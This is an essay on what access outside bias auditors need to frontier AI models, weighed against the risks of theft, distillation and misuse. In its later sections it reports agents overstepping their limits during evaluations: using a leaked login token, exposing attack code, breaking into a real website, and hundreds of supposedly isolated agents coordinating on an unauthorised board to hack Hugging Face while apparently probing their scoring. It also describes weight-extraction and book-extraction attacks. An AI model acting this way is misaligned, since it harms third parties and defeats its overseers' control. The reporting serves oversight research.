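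A list of the 20 most likely tokens is enough for an auditor to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It is less useful for the dialect tests of Hofmann and colleagues, because many of the adjectives may be too unlikely to make the list, and the auditor would then have to query the model repeatedly. Developers have reason to limit access to these probabilities because they can help someone copy a model, which is both a commercial and a security concern.

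Most of the recent restrictions concern models' reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now encrypt the reasoning they return, so customers cannot read it, according to Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. The main worry is distillation, which means training another model on the first one's output to copy some of those abilities.

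OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents distillation as a safety problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly argues that a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises an OpenAI test in which models trained on exact reasoning about coding and defensive security did better than models trained on summaries of it. In OpenAI's own attack tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

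So there is a security reason to hide the reasoning of a model that is good at hacking. But that reason is much weaker when the model is comparing two accountants, and OpenAI would want to stop rivals from copying its models even if the models were harmless. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

An auditor loses little by not seeing a model's reasoning when the aim is to detect a gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks had to count decisions to find bias because the written reasoning they checked did not mention race or sex. Reasoning could still help an auditor work out which remarks in a résumé counted against applicants, provided the auditor then checked each suspicion with new résumés.

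OpenAI's interface also limits tests of longer conversations, because when someone edits an earlier message, it drops the reasoning that followed. Suppose a screening agent reads a résumé, looks up the applicant's former employers and then decides. An auditor can change the name and rerun the whole process to measure the name's total effect. But the auditor cannot change only the name and keep the original reasoning, a test that might have shown at what stage the name began to matter.

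### Accounts, terms and rerouted prompts

Developers also restrict who can open an account and what customers may do with it. In 2025, OpenAI began to require an identity check before some customers could use its most advanced models through its programming interface. It tightened its signup controls and expanded its network monitoring in 2026, after a campaign to extract hidden reasoning that it linked to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. (OpenAI did not publish technical evidence for the link.)

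These measures make undercover queries harder, because a developer that knows the auditor's name can recognise the auditor's account. Spreading the queries over many accounts would be a bad solution. At one stage of the campaign, OpenAI noticed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, about four each. An auditor who sent hundreds of nearly identical résumés from dozens of new accounts could easily look like another attacker.

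Terms of use can also rule out some audit methods. According to the Frontier Model Forum, hostile distillation often breaks developers' rules against training other models on their models' answers. Hartmann and colleagues' method for reducing queries also trains small stand-in models on the audited model's answers. These stand-ins are useless as general chatbots, but a broadly written rule might still cover them. Written permission would remove the problem, and OpenAI defines hostile distillation as the unauthorised use of a model's outputs.

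Some safeguards change which model answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that when activity appears unsafe, the company may block the output or send the prompt to a safer or less capable model. Most résumés should never trigger this, but one from a professional penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with their owners' permission, might list enough hacking tools to do so. Without a label showing which model answered, the auditor could mistake a difference between two models for a difference in how one model treats applicants. The developer could keep the safeguard, whose stated purpose is security, and label the affected answers.

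### Training data, methods and logs

Security is usually a weaker reason for keeping training data secret than commercial secrecy or the privacy of people who appear in the data. Nevo and colleagues left training data out of their study partly because developers often collect it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they do not fully control it.

Training methods are more sensitive. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier work to techniques and know-how, with 44 kinds of attack and five new security levels. Some of these secrets can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and some leaks could make dangerous capabilities easier to build. An auditor who read the training code in a locked room could therefore still leave with valuable knowledge.

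An auditor tracing a bias back to training may not need to see the code. For example, to check whether a filter discards too much African American English, the auditor could give the developer texts in different dialects, and the developer could run the filter on them and report the share it removes from each.

Anthropic's reasons for removing material from its public risk reports include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It promises to disclose every redaction and tries to justify each one briefly. Outside reviewers get a version with far fewer redactions, and Anthropic says it would not withhold something from them merely because it was sensitive or might leak. The policy requires outside review only in certain cases, and reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities. The arrangement is still a useful precedent because Anthropic accepts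 some risk of a leak in return for credible criticism. Nothing in it would stop Anthropic from sharing its internal tests for discrimination with a bias auditor on similar terms.

Log retention differs from other security controls because it can also help auditors. Longer records help a developer investigate misuse, and by April 2026 Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The main reason to delete logs early is privacy. In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted its API logs after 30 days, while a New York bias audit is valid for a year. An auditor who arrived in December would normally have been unable to get records of January's decisions from OpenAI.

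The employer can solve most of this by saving every résumé, answer and model name itself. It has to protect those records, but it already holds the applications, so the added privacy risk is fairly small.

### What developers could relax

"Yes" in the last column means a developer could relax the control for a vetted bias auditor without releasing the weights. "Partly" means the developer could offer a substitute for some of the lost methods.

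| Control | Threat it addresses | Main reason | What the auditor loses | Could it be relaxed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-up weights | Theft; misuse of an unmonitored copy | Security | Private tests, gradients, fine-tuning and edits to activations | Partly, through a copy-resistant interface |
| Delayed or vetted-only release | Use of the model for cyberattacks or weapons | Security | All queries, including undercover ones | Yes, with supervised queries |
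| Limited token probabilities | Copying of the model | Commerce and security | Cheap tests for small shifts in probability | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning | Distillation | Security, with an obvious commercial benefit | Clues about why the model decided as it did | Yes, for hiring prompts |
| Identity checks and account monitoring | Mass extraction through fake accounts | Security and commerce | Undercover queries | Yes, if a third party vouches for the auditor |
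| Terms against training on answers | Distillation | Commerce and security | Audits that use stand-in models | Yes, with written permission |
| Blocked or rerouted prompts | Help with cyberattacks | Security | Certainty about which model answered | Yes, by labelling the answers |
| Secret training data and methods | Copying by rivals; exposure of personal data | Commerce and privacy, with some security | Ways to trace a bias to its cause | Partly, through tests the developer runs for the auditor |
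| Early deletion of logs | Exposure of users' and applicants' data | Privacy | Checks on past decisions | Yes, if the employer agrees to longer storage |

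## What each kind of access exposes to theft or misuse

Relaxing a security control for a bias auditor makes sense only if it adds little risk that someone will steal the model or use it for mass harm. Publishing a model's weights plainly raises this risk, because anyone can then download and alter them. It is much less obvious that letting an auditor collect a few thousand one-word answers about invented job applicants does.

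### The case for publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives auditors and everyone else white-box access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts independent audits for bias among the main benefits of open weights. Auditors can also check each other's work. If one team reports that a model scores women lower, another can run the same test on the same file, which nobody can change unnoticed.

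Much of the research on bias inside models already depends on open weights, including Karvonen and Marks's edit to reduce racial bias and Abdullah and Orji's work on dialects.

In 2024, US officials considered whether to stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. *Policy Approaches*, from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), sets out three options: restrict publication, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept and perhaps promote openness. The officials warned that restrictions could slow research on reducing bias, but that without them, a model that created new biological or cyber threats could reach anyone from foreign states to amateurs.

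An employer that screens résumés with an open model is in a much easier position than the one in the hiring case. It can give the auditor the weights without adding risk, because anyone can already get them, and it can keep complete logs because it runs the model itself. Sorting résumés probably doesn't require the most capable model, so some employers could avoid most of the conflict by choosing an open model. Others will prefer a closed model because it is easier to run.

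### No recall, and the argument from added risk

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that it can't be undone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to remove their safeguards.

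Irreversibility is a problem for fairness too. When an auditor finds a bias in a closed model, the developer can correct it for every customer at once. Users of an open model have to install the correction themselves, and Tse and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee they will. If many hiring vendors build on the same open model, one uncorrected bias could cost the same applicants jobs at many companies. (A vendor that wants to fix the bias can at least do so without waiting for the developer.)

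Defenders of open release usually reply that only the added risk counts, meaning the risk beyond what would exist without the release. They argue that publishing a model changes little if a similar one is already free to download. NTIA officials accepted a version of this argument, noting that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing weights. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of hardware and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

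This is a good reply for most models, but it is weakest for the ones developers guard most closely. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. A company that published its best model would therefore give attackers abilities they might otherwise have waited up to a year for, and defenders would have that much less time to prepare. Developers can also repeat the argument for every release, and ten releases that each add little may together add a lot.

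Tse and colleagues are not neutral, since some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes frontier models. But they concede that developers of open models should set more cautious thresholds for dangerous capabilities, because those developers can't add controls after release.

### What published weights leave out

Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the training data or usage logs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted around the time of the NTIA inquiry that an auditor may need the training data to explain a model's outputs.

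A few developers also publish the data and training recipe. The most thorough example is probably OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model from the company Gensyn. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) released the weights, the complete pretraining dataset, the code, a copy of the model saved every 100 training steps, and a tool for checking any step.

The checking is the new part. Normally, even someone with the data and training recipe can't reproduce a model exactly, because computers round the result of each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Over a long training run, these rounding differences produce slightly different weights, so an auditor can't tell whether a mismatch comes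 from rounding or undisclosed data.

Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition and of all the training data, so an auditor can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get the published result, down to the last bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so many auditors would each check a few steps.

This would let a bias auditor count how often a dialect appears in the data and detect whether someone had secretly added examples that favour one group. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove any bias. Their claim that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" seems too strong, because an auditor who knows exactly what went into a model still can't know how it will treat applicants without testing it.

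The exact arithmetic made training about five times slower than a well-optimised version on the same six machines. Partly for that reason, the team trained OPEN-1B on about a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scores lower on benchmarks. A frontier developer using this approach would pay much more and would also reveal its data and methods to rivals. Nobody has shown that the approach works for a model anywhere near the size of a frontier model.

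### From an open model to a closed one

In Karvonen and Marks's tests, realistic prompts produced racial gaps in the same direction in open and closed models. This is some evidence that closed models have the same biases as open ones. If so, auditors could study only the open ones.

The models that Gao and colleagues tested did not all favour the same group. If the favoured group can change from one model to the next, the size of the gap in an open model is poor evidence about the gap in a closed model.

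Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) similarly warn, in *Extracting books from production language models*, that findings about memorised text in open models "do not naturally translate" to commercial products, which have extra safeguards. They mostly tested books that an open Meta model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised. This was a useful guide to which books to try, but the amount of text they recovered varied greatly between closed models.

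An auditor can use open models in the same way, finding prompts and résumés that reveal a bias and then sending them to the closed model. This saves queries and doesn't require anyone to publish more weights, but the auditor still has to test the closed model itself.

### Giving one auditor a copy

The auditor in the hiring case wanted a private copy of the weights. This is less risky than publishing them, but if the copy leaks, the result is much the same. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

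Meta approved many researchers, whereas a bias audit might involve one firm under contract. But if audits became routine, the number of copies would grow. If each of *n* auditors has a chance *p* of losing its copy in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each auditor had a 1% chance of a leak each year, 20 auditors would have an 18% chance of at least one leak a year. The 1% is a guess, since nobody has published a leak rate for auditors. It may be too low for small firms facing the state hackers that RAND's higher security levels are meant to protect against.

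For a model that could substantially help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, an 18% annual chance would be far too high a risk to accept for a bias audit, especially since auditors can usually measure the gap with queries. The second premise is correct for copies of such models.

### Internal values and token probabilities

An auditor could also see activations or gradients through an interface while the weights stay with the developer. The risk depends on how much of the model someone could rebuild from those values. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which attackers who could compute gradients recovered an almost exact copy of a small two-layer network. None of the earlier methods scaled to commercial language models. That finding dates from 2024, so a developer would reasonably want newer evidence before giving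 an outsider unlimited gradients from a dangerous model.

The researchers' own attack needed only the access that paying customers had. It used token probabilities and a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also learned the width of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. A model's width is the number of values it passes to its last layer. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version, but did not try.

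The last layer contains a small share of a model's weights. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which Carlini and colleagues checked their method, it has about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical consequences of learning this one. Their attack was the first to show that a customer could steal even some of a commercial model's exact weights.

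OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defences, such as refusing requests for token probabilities that also use the token-adjusting setting, because access to both made the attack ten times cheaper.

A bias auditor needs much less than this. To measure a model's width, the attack needs probabilities for more distinct tokens than the width, which was 1,024 for ada. The attack would fail if the developer gave the auditor probabilities for only "yes" and "no", or for a fixed list of a hundred adjectives in a dialect test. The developer could therefore allow both tests while withholding the setting and the rest of the probabilities.

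### Recovering books with ordinary queries

Queries can also reveal training data. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models without seeing any token probabilities. They measured the result as

share recovered = words in long, nearly exact passages / words in the book

and counted only passages of at least 100 words. Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

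| Model | Share of the book recovered | Approximate cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1 |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked, while the researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. These results come from the best single run for each model, and the settings differed between models, so they don't show which model is generally safest. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. The researchers recovered nothing from a novel published after the models were trained, which is good evidence that the other text came from the training data. They told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

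Extracting training text from a model is a serious problem for copyright and possibly for privacy, but a recovered novel doesn't help anybody build a weapon. Any customer could try the same thing, so giving a bias auditor an ordinary account doesn't add to the risk.

Extracting memorized text is also no substitute for giving auditors access to secret training data. The researchers already had each book and supplied its opening words. An auditor can't learn what share of the data is in African American English by asking the model to reproduce some of it.

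### Distillation by the million

The greatest concern about queries is distillation, the training of another model on the first one's answers. Companies need an enormous number of answers to do this on an industrial scale, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and a letter Anthropic sent to US senators, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

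| Activity | Queries or exchanges |
|---|---|
| Hiring audit with 10,000 résumés per group | 20,000 |
| Facchini's study of startup founders, over 13 months | 248,400 |
| Recovery of ada's last layer | Under 20 million |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax's use of Claude, according to Anthropic | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba's use of Claude from April to June 2026, according to Anthropic | Nearly 29 million |

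Alibaba's campaign was more than 1,400 times the size of the hiring audit. The content of the answers also matters. A hiring audit mostly collects "yes" and "no" answers, which would teach another model very little. A few thousand detailed answers about hacking could be more useful to a thief than any number of these.

Chinese commentators dispute the accusations. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the complaint an attempt to hold back competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is common but alleges that these companies used fake accounts and broke its terms.

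US security agencies took Anthropic's side in September 2026. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The skills they list include legal work, customer service, writing and software engineering. Software engineering could help with cyberattacks, but copying most of these skills looks like more of a threat to American companies' market share than to public safety.

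The agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, which could harm bias audits. The warning signs they list include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and an auditor who opened an account and sent 20,000 résumés on the first day would fit that description. The developer might then alter the answers without intending to hide a bias, and the auditor could report a gap that real applicants never face or miss one that they do.

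Blocking an auditor's account would be better for the auditor than altering the model's answers, because the auditor would at least know that something had gone wrong. A developer that does alter answers should record which ones it changed and tell a verified auditor afterwards.

### Logs as training material

A company can also distil a model without querying it, by buying conversations that other people have had with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as harder to stop than direct attacks. Developers therefore have a security reason, as well as a privacy reason, to protect usage logs, because a rival could train its own model on millions of detailed conversations with a frontier model.

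The logs in the hiring case contain only one employer's résumés and the model's one-word decisions, which would hardly help a rival. An auditor should therefore ask for those logs rather than the developer's logs in general, which would contain mostly irrelevant conversations.

### When evaluators cause the incident

Two outside evaluators lost control of OpenAI's models in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but did not explicitly tell them what they could do on the open internet.

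AISI identified 19 actions in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used a login token that another company's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it connected a server containing attack code to the public internet. That setup didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the other 17 actions involved an Anthropic model and that all 19 came from 10 of 122 test runs. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that, to the best of AISI's knowledge, no real-world harm resulted.

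The second evaluator, a security company called Irregular, meant to keep its test offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so a model broke into the real site and used login details it found. OpenAI says the attack exploited a basic weakness and that Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

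OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it handles outside testing. It planned to examine how it identifies riskier evaluations, decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets rules for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests. These are sensible things to review, and a bias audit should rank among the least risky evaluations.

A bias audit rarely needs to give the model internet access or remove its usual safeguards, the two conditions behind these incidents. A model can judge a résumé without going online, and an auditor should want the safeguards on because the employer uses the model with them on.

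The main exception is an agent that looks up applicants online. The auditor can give it saved copies of web pages instead of live internet access, but should still learn from Irregular's mistake. An invented applicant may share a name or email address with a real person, and an agent with a working email account could write to that person.

### Leaks through people with permission

Neither incident involved anyone stealing a model. A case from April 2026 more closely matches the risk that an auditor's login creates. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to a limited set of testers. On the day of the announcement, members of a private online forum also gained access, reportedly with the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They kept using the model, though a person familiar with the matter said they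 didn't use it for cybersecurity. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

A bias auditor with a login to a restricted model could cause the same sort of leak, even if the audit itself is harmless. If the auditor's account accepted only résumés and returned only "yes" or "no", stolen credentials would be nearly useless to a hacker. The forum's members seem to have had access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could cut them off. Meta couldn't do that with LLaMA because the weights themselves had leaked.

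### How much risk a bias audit adds

These estimates are rough, and they assume that the auditor takes only what a hiring audit needs.

| Access | What could go wrong | Risk of mass harm that the audit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model | Large for a model well ahead of the open ones; small for one that is not |
| A private copy of the weights | A leak has the same effect as publication | Too high for a dangerous frontier model |
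| Activations and gradients through an interface | Someone might rebuild part of the model | Unknown; probably small for averages over groups of résumés |
| Token probabilities | Someone recovers the last layer or copies the model more cheaply | Very small if the auditor sees only a short list of tokens |
| Queries to a public model | Distillation; recovery of memorised text | Close to none beyond what any customer adds |
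| Queries to a restricted model | Someone steals the auditor's login | Small if the account accepts only résumés |
| The employer's own logs | Applicants lose their privacy | Close to none |
| The developer's general logs | A rival trains on them | Some, but a hiring audit doesn't need them |

The evidence is best for plain queries and token probabilities, because researchers have attacked commercial models and published the results. There is much less evidence on white-box access through an interface. A useful experiment would be to give a skilled team the activations and gradients that a bias audit of a frontier-size model requires, and report how much of the model they can rebuild.

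There is also no figure for how often auditors leak access. The LLaMA and Mythos cases show that approved outsiders can do so, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and companies may not report every leak. Developers could make an estimate easier, with little effort, by publishing how many outside evaluators they have admitted, what access each had and how many security incidents followed.

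## Structured access and evaluators inside the companies

The third premise is that no arrangement gives an auditor deep access without raising the risk of theft or misuse. Taken literally, this is almost certainly true, since even a careful auditor adds a little risk. The claim worth testing is that no arrangement keeps the added risk small. Structured access is meant to keep it small by having the auditor work through an interface or under supervision, limiting who may do what, and leaving the weights with the developer.

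### From customer accounts to desks in the office

In 2022, Toby Shevlane argued for structured access as a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it entirely inside the company. An ordinary customer account is a weak form of structured access, because the customer can use the model without holding a copy and the developer can close the account. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what outside researchers would need beyond that. Charnock and colleagues build on both works in their 2026 survey of the options.

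The simplest option is a research interface, which is a customer account with extra permissions. The auditor might get token probabilities, control over how the model picks its next token, or permission to fine-tune the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each offered some control of this kind. For a hiring audit, the most useful provision may be a promise to keep the audited version available. Charnock and colleagues value stable access because it lets other people repeat a test, and Facchini lost access to three of four models within a year.

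An auditor who needs activations could run a remote experiment, in which the developer runs the auditor's program on its own servers and only the result leaves. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish men's résumés from women's. With 10,000 résumés and a layer 8,192 values wide, the raw activations come to about 82 million numbers, even with only one set per résumé. The difference between the two groups' averages is only 8,192 numbers. If the program trains a small classifier to guess each applicant's sex from the activations, the auditor needs only the classifier's accuracy, which is a single number. All three requests count as grey-box access, since they cover only one layer's activations, but the last result would be almost useless to someone trying to rebuild the model.

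Documents and training data may be easier to show people in person. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for this, such as supervised reading rooms, background checks, and accounts that expire automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, adds monitored company laptops and "clean teams", whose members can see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Clean teams matter for auditors with several clients, who might unintentionally pass one developer's training methods to another.

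Embedded evaluation gives outsiders the most access. The evaluators work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. They could see things that no interface would show, such as an internal argument about whether a test result was bad enough to delay a launch.

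### The auditor has secrets too

All of these arrangements protect the developer, but the auditor also needs protection, because a developer that sees the test résumés can prepare the model for them. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets.

Let M be the model's owner and E the evaluator. I_M is everything the owner knows or holds, and I_E is the same for the evaluator. Each has a private set, P_M or P_E, which it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a set of things it may demand from the other: R_E is the part of I_M that the evaluator requires, and R_M is the part of I_E that the owner requires. A privacy problem exists if

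P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ or P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

and a mutual privacy problem exists if both are true. The first condition means that the evaluator requires something the owner wants to keep private, and the second is the reverse. (The paper's explanation in words swaps the two parties, but the formula is clear.)

In the hiring case, P_M contains the weights, the training data and probably the activations. P_E contains the test résumés, the list of matched pairs and perhaps the tolerance. If the auditor wants only "yes" and "no" answers from a model that the public can already query, the first condition fails because R_E contains nothing the developer needs to hide. The condition holds if the auditor also asks for activations.

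The second condition is less obvious, because the developer has no particular need to read résumés. But it does want to check that the auditor is following the agreed rules and not, for example, collecting answers to train a rival model. The easiest way to check is to read the auditor's queries, which are the test résumés. So even a plain black-box audit can create a privacy problem for the auditor.

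Existing interfaces do little to keep an auditor's data and methods secret from the developer. When an auditor sends queries to the developer's servers, the developer can log them. Some companies offer not to keep customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. Because of this risk, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark had OpenAI's o3 model tested on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private ones. Remote experiments can expose the auditor's method as well as the data. In one proposed design, the developer must read and approve all of the auditor's code before running it.

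Embedded evaluators may have the least privacy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, company equipment and workspace. An auditor who wrote test résumés on a developer-managed laptop would have to trust the developer not to read them.

Résumés are easier to replace than most test questions. Experts need a long time to write a good set of biology problems, but an auditor can make thousands of new résumés from templates. The auditor needs to keep them secret only until the model has answered, and can then publish the method and write new cases the next year. A developer could still recognise the audit while it is under way and alter the answers. To prevent this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets and tells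 each side only what it is entitled to know. The intermediary could confirm to the developer that the queries were résumés, and to the auditor that the usual model had answered them. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult, presumably because the developer would have to give up some control.

They also consider the objection that secrecy makes audits worse. Anthropic once said it could have helped METR, then called ARC, find more worrying behaviour in a model if it had known more about METR's approach. The objection is fair for audits of dangerous capabilities, because developers often know best how to get the most out of a model. A bias auditor mostly needs the model to behave as usual, so the developer's help is less valuable.

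### How deep, and how certain

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, which they designed for tests of dangerous capabilities.

Access Level 1 gives evaluators black-box access to the model before release, including versions without safety training, along with the system prompt and some information about the model's safeguards. Access Level 2 adds token probabilities, fine-tuning and more detail about the company's own tests. Access Level 3 adds full activations and gradients, a breakdown of the training data and complete internal reports. Evaluators should have at least 20 working days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Some evaluators who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had less than a week.

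A bias auditor would want a mix of access from these levels. The system prompt from the first level and token probabilities from the second would be more helpful than versions without safety training, which are useful for finding out whether a model can help to build a weapon but which employers don't use to screen applicants. To trace a bias to its cause, the auditor might also want the data breakdown from the third level, without the gradients. Charnock and colleagues allow for such a mix, saying that companies need not give the same depth of access in every respect.

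They think Level 2 is clearly within reach for frontier companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Level 3 is more experimental. In January 2026, they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. They think such access would make some problems much easier to detect, including biases hidden in a model's internal representations. An auditor who found such a bias would still have to show that it changes decisions.

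*Frontier AI Auditing* considers how much anyone should trust an audit's conclusions. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of a whole company, with rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system; limited internal information | Glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
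| AAL-2 | Months | Some internal values; internal documents; staff interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | White-box access; the right to examine any part of the company | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Several million dollars a year |

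An auditor who worries about being given a different model from the one the company deploys would probably need at least AAL-2, where auditors check that the two match. At AAL-1, they largely take the company's word for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible.

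These prices are far beyond what an employer would pay to check one hiring tool. But the employer only needs evidence about which model answers its queries, not an audit of the whole AI company. If an assessor verified this once for all employers, even a $600,000 bill would come to $600 each when split among 1,000 of them. Each employer would still need its own bias tests, since Karvonen and Marks found that ordinary details in an employer's prompt can bring a bias back.

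### What evaluators were allowed to see in 2026

METR has done much of the published work with this kind of access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk of AI agents inside the companies intentionally causing harm. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, which paying customers often cannot see.

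In August, METR published its findings on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They were trying to understand how the agents had behaved and why. The inquiry covered only events between 26 June and 13 July, according to Redwood Research's version of the report.

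In six days, the researchers found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents had apparently been trying to find out how a test was scoring them. The researchers also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so an audit based on a model's logs alone could mislead.

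The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to have more access: complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to rerun every model involved, and permission to run classifiers over the training data to count how often something similar had happened during training. For even more thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

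A bias auditor could use nearly the same list. The classifier could count the documents in African American English, or how often human raters marked down answers that used it, instead of looking for earlier break-ins. The developer would run it and return the totals, so the auditor would never hold the data. Retraining the model without some of its data would cost too much for an ordinary bias audit.

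Anthropic then moved from short visits to permanent ones. In September it announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would embed evaluators, and in October it began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says it aims for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company itself does.

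### Who pays and who decides what to publish

METR was not paid for its Hugging Face inquiry, according to noze. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Neither of those sources exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

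Accenture is also a major customer and business partner. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use its programming tool. The two companies also planned to develop products together. In its October statement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and it treated financial and operational dependence as threats to their independence. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but a harsh report could damage a partnership that both companies have spent a lot on.

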